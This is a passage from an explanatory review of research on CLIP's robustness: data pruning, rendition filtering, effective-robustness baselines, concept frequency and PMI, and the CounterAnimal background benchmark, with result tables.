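Pruning LAION against ImageNet-Sketch lowered accuracy on that test by 5.4 points, and pruning it against ImageNet-R lowered accuracy on that test by 3.4 points. For each of the other four tests, pruning removed fewer than 400,000 images and changed accuracy on that test by less than half a point.

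An ImageNet classifier with 68.3% accuracy on ImageNet would be expected to score about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch, but the pruned CLIP model scored 44.8%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that close matches between training and test images explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage, and that CLIP learns more general features from a large and diverse data set. When they repeated the experiment without adding ImageNet's images, the CLIP model pruned against ImageNet-Sketch scored 43.2% on sketches, compared with 27.6% for a ResNet-101 trained on ImageNet. The ResNet was more accurate on ImageNet itself (77.2% against 61.6%).

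However, this method equalises only how close the nearest training image is, not how many others are almost as close. After pruning, LAION still had 8.9 million images whose similarity to at least one test sketch was above 90% of the cut-off, while ImageNet had 131,000. The team also points out that sketches of other subjects remained in the training data.

### The 100-million subset

The same team also trained a model on only the 100 million images in LAION-200M that were most similar to the six tests. It averaged 50.7% across the tests, compared with 51.1% for a model trained on LAION-400M. A model trained on another 100 million images, chosen by a general deduplication method, averaged only 43.7%.

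The other three quarters of LAION may still be useful, because the team chose the subset by looking at the test images, so it favours the objects and styles in those tests. On two digit-reading tests, which look nothing like ImageNet, removing the images least similar to an ImageNet test often lowered accuracy. The experiment shows that having images relevant to a particular test can matter far more than the total number of images, as we would expect if much of CLIP's accuracy came from coverage.

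### Training on photographs only

Removing near copies of the test sketches doesn't show how CLIP would perform if it had seen no sketches. In *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024) tried to remove the entire style. They labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural, renditions or ambiguous, mostly by texture. Images that kept fine texture counted as natural, while those with flat or simplified texture, such as sketches and cartoons, counted as renditions.

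They trained classifiers on these labels and set them strictly enough that about 98% of the images assigned to a category belonged there. Of 200 million images, this left 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions, and they treated the rest as ambiguous. They cleaned the test sets the same way, since those were also mixed. In a sample of 1,000 ImageNet-R images, for example, only 859 were clearly renditions.

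They then trained the same CLIP architecture on several sets of 57 million images. The table shows average accuracy on the cleaned tests:

| Training images | Tests with photographs | Tests with renditions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of LAION-200M | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |

The model trained on natural images did slightly better on photographs than the model trained on the random sample, so it wasn't weaker in general. But its accuracy on renditions was less than half as high.

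The researchers repeated the comparison with training sets of 4 million to 57 million images. At every size, the model trained only on natural images reached about 40% of the other model's accuracy on most rendition tests, so adding more photographs did not make up for the missing styles.

Still, training on photographs evidently helped models somewhat in recognising drawings. When the team added renditions to sets of natural images, models that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach the same accuracy on rendition tests.

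The comparison did not control for which objects appear in the natural images, so the filter may have removed most examples of objects that people usually draw. The random sample also contains many ambiguous images, such as collages. But the missing renditions are probably the main cause of the gap, because adding 13 million clear renditions was enough to match the random sample on the rendition tests.

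The team concludes that training on web data "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to new domains, and presents this as a direct challenge to the earlier pruning study. They ran their classifiers on the LAION set pruned against all six tests and found that at least 6.4% of it, roughly 12 million images, were still renditions, compared with at least 7.9% before pruning.

The measurements in the two studies are compatible. CLIP doesn't need near copies of the test sketches to recognise them, but it does need many sketches or similar images. The studies differ on whether high accuracy after pruning shows that CLIP learned general features, and the 2024 experiment makes that interpretation much less plausible for renditions.

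The 2024 experiment found no such effect for photographs. The model trained on natural images had about the same effective robustness as models trained on all of LAION when tested on ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A (photographs chosen because they fool ImageNet classifiers). Sketches and cartoons therefore don't seem necessary for robustness to unusual viewpoints or backgrounds. The robustness could still come from training data that resembles the tests, since web photographs may show objects from more viewpoints and in more places than ImageNet does.

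### Known styles and new objects

Mayilvahanan and colleagues had left open whether a model can combine what it learns from photographs of dogs and sketches of cats to recognise a sketch of a dog. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested this by composing training sets themselves. They started with captioned photographs and added images from DomainNet, a collection that shows the same classes of objects as photographs, clip art, infographics, paintings, quick drawings and sketches. They kept the size of the training sets similar and always tested the models on sketches of the same classes:

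| Training data | Accuracy on the test sketches |
| --- | --- |
| Photographs only | 19.5% |
| Photographs and sketches of some other DomainNet classes | 19.2% |
| Photographs and all the other styles, but no sketches | 30.1% |
| The same plus sketches of some other DomainNet classes | 28.1% |
| Photographs, the other styles and sketches of objects outside DomainNet | 36.9% |
| Photographs, the other styles and sketches that include the tested classes | 44.3% |

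Adding other styles to the training data raised accuracy on sketches by 10.6 points, even though the model had seen no DomainNet sketches. This transfer closed about 40% of the accuracy gap between training only on photographs and training on sketches of the tested classes. Adding sketches of unrelated objects closed about 70% of it.

Surprisingly, sketches of some other DomainNet classes slightly lowered accuracy. Kempf and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate the sketch style with the classes it had seen as sketches, and so wrongly favoured them when choosing among all the DomainNet classes. Sketches of objects that were not among the possible answers did help, which supports this explanation. So adding varied images can also create a new spurious feature if a style appears with only some of the classes.

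Transfer also failed for quick drawings, which are very crude. A model trained on quick drawings of some classes reached 50.7% accuracy on quick drawings of those classes but only 1.7% on those of other classes. Analysis of the network suggested that it processed quick drawings largely separately from other images, so what it learned about an object from photographs didn't carry over to quick drawings.

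Kempf and colleagues think the pruned LAION sets resembled their setting with many styles and sketches of other objects, which would explain the small drop in accuracy after pruning. They say this needs more analysis, and their own training sets had only about 0.5 to 10 million images. *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks* (2025) studies CLIP pretrained on real web data and tests it only on combinations of concepts that never occur together in that data.

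### Does the baseline favour CLIP?

The baseline for effective robustness is also a problem, because ImageNet is in-distribution for ImageNet classifiers but not for models trained on Flickr or LAION. A web-trained model's ImageNet accuracy understates its accuracy on data like its training data, so its predicted accuracy on the shifted test is too low and the model looks robust.

For illustration, suppose two models both score 40% on ImageNetV2:

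- The model trained on ImageNet scores 50% on ImageNet and 30% on new images from YFCC, the Flickr collection.
- The model trained on YFCC scores 44% on ImageNet and 46% on new YFCC images.

With ImageNet as the baseline, the ImageNet model loses 10 points and the YFCC model loses 4, so the YFCC model looks more robust. With YFCC as the baseline, the ImageNet model gains 10 points and the YFCC model loses 6, so the ImageNet model looks more robust.

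Shi, Carlini and colleagues found this reversal in real models in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*. They built a YFCC test set by matching captions to ImageNet class names and compared 36 ImageNet models with 13 YFCC models. On ImageNetV2, the YFCC models were mostly more robust relative to ImageNet accuracy, and the ImageNet models were mostly more robust relative to YFCC accuracy.

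Their solution is to predict shifted accuracy from both tests:

β(x, y) = expit(w₁ · logit(x) + w₂ · logit(y) + b)

Here x is accuracy on ImageNet, y is accuracy on a test drawn from the web data, and expit is the inverse of the logit function. The weights w₁ and w₂ and the constant b come from fitting the formula to models trained on ImageNet, on the web data or on mixtures of the two. The table shows average effective robustness over ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet:

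| Models | Prediction from ImageNet only | Prediction from both tests |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Trained on YFCC | +2.59 points | +0.77 points |
| Trained on LAION | +5.96 points | 0.00 points |
| Trained on ImageNet (compared with LAION) | −5.05 points | −0.02 points |

Shi and colleagues conclude that zero-shot CLIP models are not more effectively robust than standard classifiers. A LAION model still recognises sketches much better than an ImageNet model with the same ImageNet accuracy, but its accuracy on sketches is about what we would expect from its accuracy on both ImageNet and LAION images.

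LAION contains many renditions, such as sketches, so a test drawn from LAION probably contains some too. A model that has learned to recognise sketches will do better on that test, and under the new formula this gain counts as ordinary accuracy. The robustness score therefore excludes some of the benefit of training on similar images, which is reasonable if robustness is supposed to mean transfer to unfamiliar ones.

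The formula may also remove real differences in robustness between LAION and ImageNet models, because it is fitted to both groups and each group tends to do better on images from its own dataset. As a check, the researchers applied it to LAION models from OpenCLIP that they hadn't used to fit it. Average effective robustness fell from 22.6 points to 1.3, but 7.5 points remained on ImageNet-R. The method also requires knowing a model's training data, so it can't be used on OpenAI's CLIP, whose training data isn't public.

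### Distortions that are rare on the web

Another way to measure transfer is to test models on images that almost certainly don't occur on the web. *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild* (2025) argues for harder tests of this general kind. The older test ImageNet-C adds distortions such as blur and noise to ImageNet photographs, but blurry and noisy pictures are common in LAION. *LAION-C* (Li, Klein and colleagues, 2025) replaces these with six artificial distortions, such as rebuilding a picture as a mosaic of other pictures, covering it with stickers or redrawing it as bent vertical lines. On a measure of the distance between image collections, LAION-C is about 70 from LAION, compared with about 40 for ImageNet-C.

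Researchers tested 58 models on images distorted in six ways, and asked 19 people to classify the same images into 16 broad classes. The best models were far more accurate than the best person on images with stickers, geometric shapes or a checkerboard of light and dark squares. They were about as accurate as the best person on the other three distortions, although people beat every model when the vertical-line distortion was strongest. The models had probably never seen such images, so this is good evidence that their robustness transfers to new distortions.

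The evidence about web data in particular is weaker, because most of the large models had also been tuned on ImageNet. Nine models pretrained on the same 2 billion LAION image-text pairs also differed widely in accuracy, so the training images can't be the only factor. Familiarity with the distortions still helped a great deal. Tuning one of the large models on images with the same six distortions raised its average accuracy on them from 57% to 88%.

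Even genuine transfer doesn't show that a model has stopped using spurious features. Li and colleagues think the best models succeed by combining many cues, probably including background pixels. If stickers cover most of a boat, the water around it still suggests the right answer, and a model that uses the water will look more robust than one that uses only the boat. The models also made different mistakes from people, and their mistakes were no more like people's than those of older models were.

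### What diversity means for a spurious feature

A model could recognise a cow on a beach through coverage, because its training data include enough cows on beaches. It could also do so through transfer, having learned what cows look like from pictures of them in barns, on roads and in snow, even if it has never seen one on a beach. Coverage requires examples of each unusual combination, which may be rare even among billions of images, whereas transfer requires only enough variety to make the background an unreliable cue for cows.

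Mayilvahanan and colleagues tested CLIP on Waterbirds, which pastes birds onto land or water backgrounds, and found that it was more likely to classify a bird correctly when the image closely resembled one in LAION. This is some evidence that CLIP's accuracy depends on having similar images in its training data, but it is only a correlation, and the images with close matches may also be easier.

A data set can also be diverse in one respect and uniform in another. Training on only LAION's photographs gave as much robustness on ObjectNet as training on all of LAION, but far less on sketches. Calling a data set "diverse" therefore doesn't tell us which spurious features it will discourage. A direct test for backgrounds would be to remove every picture of a cow on a beach from the training data, retrain the model and test it on cows on beaches. If accuracy fell to the level of a model trained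 only on cows on grass, the original model's success would have come from having pictures of cows on beaches in its training data.

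## Does accuracy on a concept depend on how often it was seen?

If CLIP recognises a cow on a beach because its training data contain cows on beaches, its accuracy should depend on how many such images the data contain. Researchers first studied this relationship for single concepts, such as "cow" or "eggnog". A concept's frequency is the number of pretraining samples in which it appears.

Udandarao, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data*, compared concept frequency with performance for 10 CLIP models and 24 text-to-image models, which generate pictures from written prompts. The CLIP models had learned from CC-3M, CC-12M, YFCC-15M or LAION-400M, which contain between 3 and 400 million image-caption pairs from the web. The text-to-image models had learned from a fifth set, LAION-Aesthetics. The team counted concepts as follows:

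1. They collected 4,029 concepts from 27 tests. These were class names for classification tests, and nouns from captions or prompts for the others.
2. They searched the captions for each concept. If a concept had several words, the caption had to contain all of them.
3. They used RAM++, a model that tags images, to find the images that show the concept.
4. They counted a sample only if both its caption and its image matched.

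Requiring a concept to appear in both the image and the caption matters because web captions often describe something other than what the picture shows. The caption and image shared no concept in 5% of the pairs in LAION-400M and 36% of those in YFCC-15M. The counts are still rough, partly because the team set a high tagging threshold to avoid false matches, which also excludes some real ones.

### Equal gains for ten times the data

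For all the CLIP models, average accuracy rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of concept frequency:

accuracy ≈ a + b · log₁₀(frequency)

Here a is the predicted accuracy for a concept with one sample, and b is the gain from having ten times as many samples. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a is 10% and b is 10 points:

| Samples of the concept | Predicted accuracy (illustrative) |
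| --- | --- |
| 100 | 30% |
| 1,000 | 40% |
| 10,000 | 50% |
| 100,000 | 60% |

Raising accuracy from 30% to 40% takes 900 more samples, while raising it from 50% to 60% takes 90,000 more. The team describes this as linear improvements needing exponentially more data.

The pattern also held for image search, for different prompts and for two variants of CLIP's training objective. The text-to-image models showed a similar trend on automatic scores. Existing human ratings of their pictures were less consistent, so the team asked six people to judge Stable Diffusion's pictures of 360 public figures. The model's accuracy again rose with the logarithm of how often a person's name appeared in the training captions.

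The real numbers are less tidy than the formula. This table shows the average classification accuracy of four CLIP models with the same architecture, ViT-B/16:

| Samples of the concept | CC-3M | CC-12M | YFCC-15M | LAION-400M |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 4.3% | 16.5% | 20.8% | 51.8% |
| 1–10 | 12.0% | 25.6% | 25.1% | 52.1% |
| 10–100 | 17.2% | 32.1% | 29.7% | 57.1% |
| 100–1,000 | 27.5% | 45.7% | 38.7% | 61.3% |
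| 1,000–10,000 | 39.2% | 57.1% | 46.0% | 70.7% |

Leaving out the concepts with no samples, ten times as many samples go with a gain of between 4 and 14 points.

### Two controls

Models may be more accurate on frequent concepts only because the training data contain more near copies of the test images for those concepts. To check this, Udandarao and colleagues used the pruning method of Mayilvahanan and colleagues to remove the 50 million images most similar to test images from LAION-200M. A ViT-B/32 CLIP model trained on the remaining 150 million was much less accurate overall, but its accuracy still rose with the logarithm of concept frequency. According to the appendix, the pruning compared LAION with ImageNet's test images, so close matches to images in the other 16 classification tests may have remained.

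The second control used SynthCI-30M, a set of 30 million computer-generated images and captions whose mix of concepts differs from the web's. The trend appeared there too, so it doesn't seem to depend on something peculiar to web photographs or their captions.

### The rare concepts

In all the pretraining sets, more than two thirds of concepts have almost negligible frequencies relative to the size of the data. Largely the same concepts are rare in each set, even though the developers collected and filtered their data differently. The correlation between two sets' concept frequencies ranges from 0.63 (CC-3M and LAION-400M) to 0.97 (CC-12M and YFCC-15M). Another crawl of the web will therefore probably contain few examples of much the same concepts.

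To test models on these concepts, the team built Let It Wag!, a set of about 130,000 images of 290 concepts that are rare in LAION-400M, such as eggnog, the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird. Half of them have fewer than 100 matched samples in LAION-400M. The team downloaded only images dated after January 2023, to limit overlap with the pretraining data, and checked the labels by hand. All 40 CLIP models they tested did worse on Let It Wag! than on ImageNet. Seven of them allow some useful comparisons:

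| Model | Training data | ImageNet | Let It Wag! |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION-400M | 60.2% | 32.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | LAION-400M | 67.0% | 39.1% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-400M | 72.7% | 46.6% |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 75.3% | 51.0% |
| ViT-bigG/14 | LAION-2B | 80.1% | 63.5% |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 75.5% | 45.3% |
| ViT-L/14 | MetaCLIP-400M | 76.2% | 52.8% |

Training ViT-L/14 on five times as many LAION images added 4.4 points on rare concepts. With the same data and patch size, replacing ViT-L/14 with ViT-bigG/14, which has about six times as many parameters, added 12.5 points on rare concepts but only 4.8 on ImageNet. Reducing the patch size from 32 to 16 pixels added between 6 and 7 points on each test.

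The mix of images also matters. OpenAI's training set and MetaCLIP-400M are equally large, and the ViT-L/14 models trained on them are less than a point apart on ImageNet, but the MetaCLIP model is 7.5 points better on rare concepts. The obvious explanation is that MetaCLIP's developers rebalanced the concepts when they selected the data, though the models may also have been trained differently.

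The accuracy gap between ImageNet and Let It Wag! reflects more than frequency, because many of the rare concepts are bird species or aircraft models, such as the Airbus A300B4 and A310, that are hard to tell apart however many pictures a model is trained on. Comparing models on the same test avoids this problem, and researchers now use Let It Wag! this way. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026), for instance, uses it to evaluate a method that clusters training images by visual similarity.

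### Does frequency cause accuracy?

The log-linear law describes a pattern across different concepts within one model. It isn't direct evidence of what would happen if the model saw more pictures of the same concept, because rare concepts differ from common ones in other ways. *The Neglected Tails in Vision-Language Models* (2024) reports that CLIP scores between 60% and 80% on ImageNet overall but below 10% on more than ten of its classes, including the night snake, and presumes that these classes are rare in the pretraining data. But the low accuracy on the night snake could also come from confusion with the several other snakes in ImageNet.

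Among the four ViT-B/16 models, accuracy on a concept also depends on more than how often that concept was seen. With 100 to 1,000 samples of a concept, average accuracy is 27.5% for the model trained on CC-3M and 61.3% for the one trained on LAION-400M. The LAION model does better on concepts with at most ten samples than the CC-12M model does on concepts with hundreds. The concepts in each frequency range differ between data sets, but this probably makes the effect look smaller than it is, since a concept with only ten samples among 400 million pairs is likely to be obscure. So the other images seem to help a great deal, perhaps because a model that has seen many birds needs fewer pictures of a new one.

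Wen, Zhao and colleagues (2024) found in *What Makes CLIP More Robust to Long-Tailed Pre-Training Data?* that CLIP's accuracy on an ImageNet class is only weakly correlated with the class's frequency, and that the correlation weakens as the training data grow. These findings are compatible with the log-linear law, because Udandarao and colleagues averaged accuracy over many concepts of similar frequency. Averaging removes the differences between individual concepts, so it can produce a clear log-linear trend even if frequency predicts little about any one of them.

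Wen and colleagues also found that large CLIP models don't simply guess common classes more often, which would amount to using frequency itself as a spurious feature. They attribute this partly to CLIP's training task. An ordinary classifier chooses among all classes at every step, so rare classes always compete with common ones, whereas CLIP chooses only among the captions in the current batch. When they trained an ordinary classifier on a random subset of the classes at each step, its predictions also became less biased towards frequent classes.

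When the largest models fail on a class, they usually confuse it with a few similar classes. Some of these errors may be unrelated to the number of training images, since ImageNet has separate classes called "sunglass" and "sunglasses".

The best evidence for a causal effect comes from removing images. Wen and colleagues cut the rarest classes in ImageNet-Captions to one image each, or none, and CLIP trained from scratch on this data failed on those classes. Accuracy was much better when they instead used the fixed text encoder of a CLIP model already trained on web data. So seeing images of a concept matters, but a model can partly make up for missing images with what it has learned from text. The text encoder's own training data probably included the names of these classes, so this doesn't show that CLIP can recognise something entirely new to it.

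### Where the law bends

For the smaller training sets, accuracy drops when a concept has no matched samples, as the law would suggest. For LAION-400M, it hardly changes. The ViT-B/16 model scores 51.8% on concepts with no samples and 52.1% on concepts with one to ten. The larger ViT-L/14 scores slightly higher on concepts with no samples (60.4% against 58.9%).

A model's accuracy on concepts with a count of zero may reflect a counting error. In 400 million image-text pairs, such a concept may well appear under another name or in images that the tagger missed, which is why Udandarao and colleagues left these concepts out of their main plots. But the model may also have learned enough from related concepts to recognise them. The data don't separate these two explanations, and only the second would count as zero-shot learning in the strict sense.

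At the other end, accuracy dips for some concepts with more than 10,000 samples in CC-3M and CC-12M. The team suggests two causes:

- Some frequent words are ambiguous. "Watch", "bear", "bridge" and "cloud" have several meanings, so many of the samples may not show the object in the test.
- Some frequent concepts are very broad. "Dog" covers many breeds, and accuracy depends on which of them the test contains.

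Extra samples would be less useful in both cases, since a thousand more captions containing "watch" may add few wristwatches.

### From single concepts to pairs

For spurious features, how often two concepts appear together matters more than how often each one appears. But rare pairs, such as cows on beaches, aren't a problem if a model can learn "cow" and "beach" separately and combine them.

In *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues tested whether CLIP can handle new combinations of familiar objects. They took two standard sets of captioned photographs and kept the samples whose objects each appeared in the pretraining data, but never all together. They then measured how often CLIP ranked the right image in its top ten for a caption, and the right caption in its top ten for an image.

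CLIP did about as well on new combinations as on familiar ones when searching for images, and only slightly worse when searching for captions. Its success rose with the logarithm of the geometric mean of the objects' frequencies. For two objects, this is the square root of the product:

f_avg = √(f₁ · f₂)

Suppose one object has 1,000,000 samples and another has 100. The geometric mean is 10,000. Adding 9,900 samples of the rare object would raise it to 100,000, as would adding 99 million samples of the common one. The rarest object therefore limits performance, and Wiedemer and colleagues recommend balancing how often objects occur.

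They conclude that CLIP learns objects independently of each other. However, "never together" is a weak condition, because a combination of three objects counts as new even if the model has seen each pair many times. A combination also counts as seen only if the caption mentions all the objects, and captions often leave some out. This is probably why 89% to 98% of the image-to-caption samples counted as new.

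Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found that pairs do matter. They measured how typical a pair of words is by its pointwise mutual information, or PMI:

PMI(c₁, c₂) = log( p(c₁, c₂) / (p(c₁) · p(c₂)) )

Here p(c₁, c₂) is the probability that a caption contains both words, and p(c₁) · p(c₂) is what that probability would be if the words were independent. Suppose that, of 400 million captions, 400,000 contain "cow", 4 million contain "grass" and 4 million contain "beach". By chance, "cow" would appear with each of the other words in 4,000 captions. If it appears with "grass" in 40,000, the ratio is 10 and the PMI is about 2.3. If it appears with "beach" in 400, the ratio is 0.1 and the PMI is about −2.3.

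Because PMI divides by the frequencies of the single words, it isolates the effect of the pairing. Qu and Xie calculated it from LAION-400M's captions and used an image generator to make 200,000 pictures of an ImageNet object together with something else. They then tested how often a ViT-B/32 CLIP model trained on LAION-400M correctly named the ImageNet object. Accuracy was 14 points higher on the 5% of images whose pairs had the highest PMI than on the 5% with the lowest. The correlation between PMI and accuracy was 0.97, which must be for averages over groups of images, since the model is either right or wrong on a single image.

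An image generator may draw strange combinations badly, which could explain part of the gap. So Qu and Xie also pasted small pictures of other objects onto real ImageNet photographs, covering at most a tenth of the original size. The gap on these photographs was 10 points. Tuning CLIP on such edited photographs cut the gap to 1 point on new ones, but made little difference on the generated pictures. The model had apparently learned to handle pasted objects rather than unusual pairs in general.

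Among four models trained on LAION-400M, the gap shrank only from 14.8 points for the smallest to 13.4 for the largest. But larger models gained a lot on Let It Wag!, so model size may help more with rare concepts than with rare pairings.

The effect also appears in systems built on CLIP. Qu and Xie tested LLaVA, a language model that receives images through CLIP's image encoder. On open-ended questions, its accuracy was 15 points lower for the least typical combinations than for the most typical. A version that uses OpenAI's CLIP had a gap of 13 points, even though the PMI values came from LAION. This would make sense if OpenAI's private data have much the same mix of concepts as the public crawls.

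These results conflict less with those of Wiedemer and colleagues than they seem to. Recognising either object helps CLIP find a photograph of a dog and an umbrella, but the umbrella is a distraction when CLIP has to name the dog. Two objects can also never appear together because they are rare. If each appears in 10,000 of 400 million samples, we would expect to see them together 0.25 times by chance, so a count of zero doesn't make the pairing unusual. CLIP may therefore handle a natural combination it hasn't seen, yet still be misled by an object that normally appears with different things.

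### Why more of the same data adds rare pairings slowly

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, varied the number of training images separately from the number of pairings between two properties. They trained ResNet-50s to name both properties in simple images, such as a digit and its colour. In one experiment, each value of one property appeared with only one value of the other. Accuracy fell by 60 to 80% on unseen combinations, and using four times as many training images made little difference.

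In the extreme case where every 3 is red and every 7 is blue, a model can't learn from the data whether "3" refers to the shape or the colour, however many red 3s it sees. But training on more of the possible combinations of properties did help. When the training data included less than 10% of them, accuracy on the unseen ones was no better than guessing. With more than 75%, it was above 90% on most of the data sets. By then the models had learned to represent an image roughly as the sum of one vector for each property, so they could represent a new combination by adding the vectors for its properties. Pretrained models, including CLIP, did better than models trained from scratch, but they also improved when the classifier using their features was trained on more combinations.

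Web data are less extreme, since they contain some cows on beaches. But if we made the imaginary collection of 400 million captions ten times larger by drawing more from the same source, the cows on grass would increase from 40,000 to 400,000 and the cows on beaches from 400 to 4,000. The ratio would still be 100 to 1, and the PMI of both pairs would not change. If the log-linear law applied to pairs, with b at 10 points, accuracy would rise by 10 points for both and the gap would stay at 20 points.

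In practice, the gap would probably shrink somewhat, because accuracy on cows on grass can't rise above 100% and because other images seem to help with rare concepts. But collecting the rare pairings directly would take far less data. In this example, 3,600 more pictures of cows on beaches would bring that pairing to 4,000 samples. Reaching 4,000 by enlarging the whole dataset would take 3.6 billion more image-caption pairs.

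## Do larger models and data sets rely less on backgrounds?

Larger CLIP models lose less accuracy when an animal appears against an unusual background, and so do models trained on better-filtered data. Adding more images from the same source helps little, as we would expect if the ratio of common to rare pairings of animal and background stays the same. But larger models make fewer mistakes of every kind, and backgrounds seem to cause about the same share of the mistakes that remain.

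### How CounterAnimal chose its photographs

Much of the evidence comes from CounterAnimal, the collection of animals in common and uncommon surroundings. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built it in four steps:

1. They downloaded 300 to 800 recent photos of each animal from iNaturalist, a site where people share wildlife observations, using animal names from ImageNet.
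2. They removed poor photos, including those in which the animal was largely hidden or didn't fill most of the picture.
3. They labelled the backgrounds by hand, for example as snow, grass, water or sky.
4. They tested a ViT-B/32 CLIP model trained on LAION-400M on every animal and background. If accuracy on an animal varied by more than 5% between backgrounds, they put the background with the highest accuracy in the common group and the one with the lowest in the counter group.

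This left 45 animals, with 7,174 photos in the common group and 5,926 in the counter group. The model recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% of those on grass, and 87.8% of vultures in the sky but 41.8% of those in trees.

The groups therefore depend on one model's accuracy rather than on how common each background is. To check whether the groups match background frequency, the team searched LAION-5B, a larger LAION collection, and counted the backgrounds in the 100 most relevant images for each animal. The common group's background was more frequent for 36 of the 44 animals listed.

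The arctic fox was an exception. It had 23 images on snow and 26 on grass, yet the model was 41 points less accurate on grass. Arctic foxes are white in winter and mostly brown in summer, so they often look different on grass than on snow. In such cases, the gap may come from the animal's appearance as well as the background.

### More parameters, more images and better filtering

The effect of size is clearest among models trained on the same data. The table gives results for five CLIP models trained on LAION-2B, from smallest to largest. The odds ratio in the last column is calculated from the two accuracies.

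| Model | Common group | Counter group | Gap | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ViT-B/16 | 73.2% | 53.2% | 20.0 points | 2.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 points | 2.4 |
| ViT-H/14 | 85.7% | 73.1% | 12.6 points | 2.2 |
| ViT-G/14 | 86.8% | 73.3% | 13.5 points | 2.4 |
| ViT-bigG/14 | 87.6% | 77.0% | 10.6 points | 2.1 |

The gap roughly halves from the smallest model to the largest. Wang and colleagues conclude that larger models are more robust to spurious features.

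However, a gap in percentage points tends to shrink as accuracy approaches 100%, even if the background matters just as much. The odds ratio roughly adjusts for this. The odds are the number of correct answers per wrong answer, and the ratio divides the odds in the common group by those in the counter group. For ViT-B/16, the odds are 2.7 in the common group and 1.1 in the counter group, so the ratio is 2.4. It is still 2.4 for ViT-G/14 and falls only to 2.1 for ViT-bigG/14. By this measure, most of the gain from size is a general gain in accuracy.

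Wang and colleagues report that their conclusions also hold when they measure effective robustness. The odds ratio is a cruder measure, but it doesn't depend on the choice of baseline models.

Raw gaps can be misleading for weak models. A ViT-B/32 trained on 14 million image-text pairs has a gap of only 14.3 points, smaller than that of a ViT-L/14 trained on LAION-2B, but it recognises just 25.9% of the animals in the common group and 11.7% in the counter group.

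The average gap also hides differences between animals. Among models trained on LAION-400M, replacing ViT-B/16 with ViT-L/14 increased the gap for about 40% of the animals. The larger model recognised 85.9% of garter snakes on grass, up from 61.5%, but only 18.5% of those on earth, down from 22.1%. Many animals have about 100 or 200 photos per group, so some of these changes are probably noise, but the change for garter snakes is large enough that it is hard to dismiss as noise.

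To separate the effects of data, we can compare ViT-L/14 models trained on different sets. DataComp-1B and DFN-2B are web sets whose creators filtered them more strictly:

| Training data | Common group | Counter group | Gap | Odds ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LAION-400M | 80.9% | 63.3% | 17.6 points | 2.5 |
| LAION-2B | 82.2% | 66.3% | 16.0 points | 2.4 |
| OpenAI's 400 million pairs | 85.4% | 70.3% | 15.1 points | 2.5 |
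| DFN-2B | 90.8% | 80.6% | 10.2 points | 2.4 |
| DataComp-1B | 89.3% | 79.9% | 9.4 points | 2.1 |

Using five times as many LAION images reduced the gap by only 1.6 points, and by 0.9 points for ViT-B/16. Even these gains may be exaggerated, because the model that selected the photos was trained on LAION-400M. Filtering made a much larger difference. Accuracy was 13.6 points higher with DataComp-1B than with LAION-2B in the counter group, and 7.1 points higher in the common group.

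Better filtering clearly helps models handle unusual backgrounds. It is less clear that it makes them rely less on backgrounds relative to other features, since the odds ratio is the same for DFN-2B and LAION-2B.

Patch size seems to matter too. With OpenAI's data, going from ViT-B/32 to ViT-B/16 reduced the gap from 23.5 to 16.5 points, and raising the resolution of ViT-L/14 from 224 to 336 pixels reduced it from 15.1 to 13.2. But the model used to select the photos was a ViT-B/32, so they may be particularly hard for that architecture.

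*From What to How* tested CLIP on spurious features, not limited to backgrounds. It measured how reliably CLIP scores pictures of a class above distractors that share only a spurious feature with that class. Here too, larger models did consistently better. They were also better at separating pictures of the class from unrelated ImageNet pictures, so the gain may again come from general improvement rather than less reliance on spurious features.

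### Selecting photos with CLIP makes CLIP look worse

On CounterAnimal, ordinary ImageNet classifiers have smaller gaps than comparable CLIP models. A ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet has a gap of 10.0 points, while CLIP models with the same architecture have gaps of 14.4 to 20.9 points. Wang and colleagues take this as evidence that CLIP isn't generally more robust than ImageNet models, and they support this claim with a theorem about a simplified version of CLIP's loss.

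However, CounterAnimal contains only animals and backgrounds for which a CLIP model showed an accuracy gap. Picking a model's best and worst backgrounds would produce a gap even if the differences came entirely from chance, and chance differences usually don't carry over to other models. For example, the CLIP model used for selection was 17.5 points more accurate on beavers in water than on beavers on grass, while a ViT-B/16 trained on the same data was 9.3 points less accurate on beavers in water.

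The selection also depended on the prompt. When the team replaced its single prompt with the average of OpenAI's 80 prompts, the gap for the model used for selection fell from 30.2 to 23.5 points.

Wang and colleagues also ran the opposite experiment. They repeated the selection with a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and called the result CounterAnimal-I. These are the gaps on both sets:

| Model | Photos selected with CLIP | Photos selected with an ImageNet model |
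| --- | --- | --- |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 15.4 points | 27.7 points |
| ViT-B/16, ImageNet | 10.0 points | 18.4 points |
| CLIP ViT-B/32, LAION-400M | 30.2 points | 19.7 points |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, LAION-2B | 20.0 points | 16.5 points |
| CLIP ViT-B/16, OpenAI's data | 16.5 points | 17.1 points |

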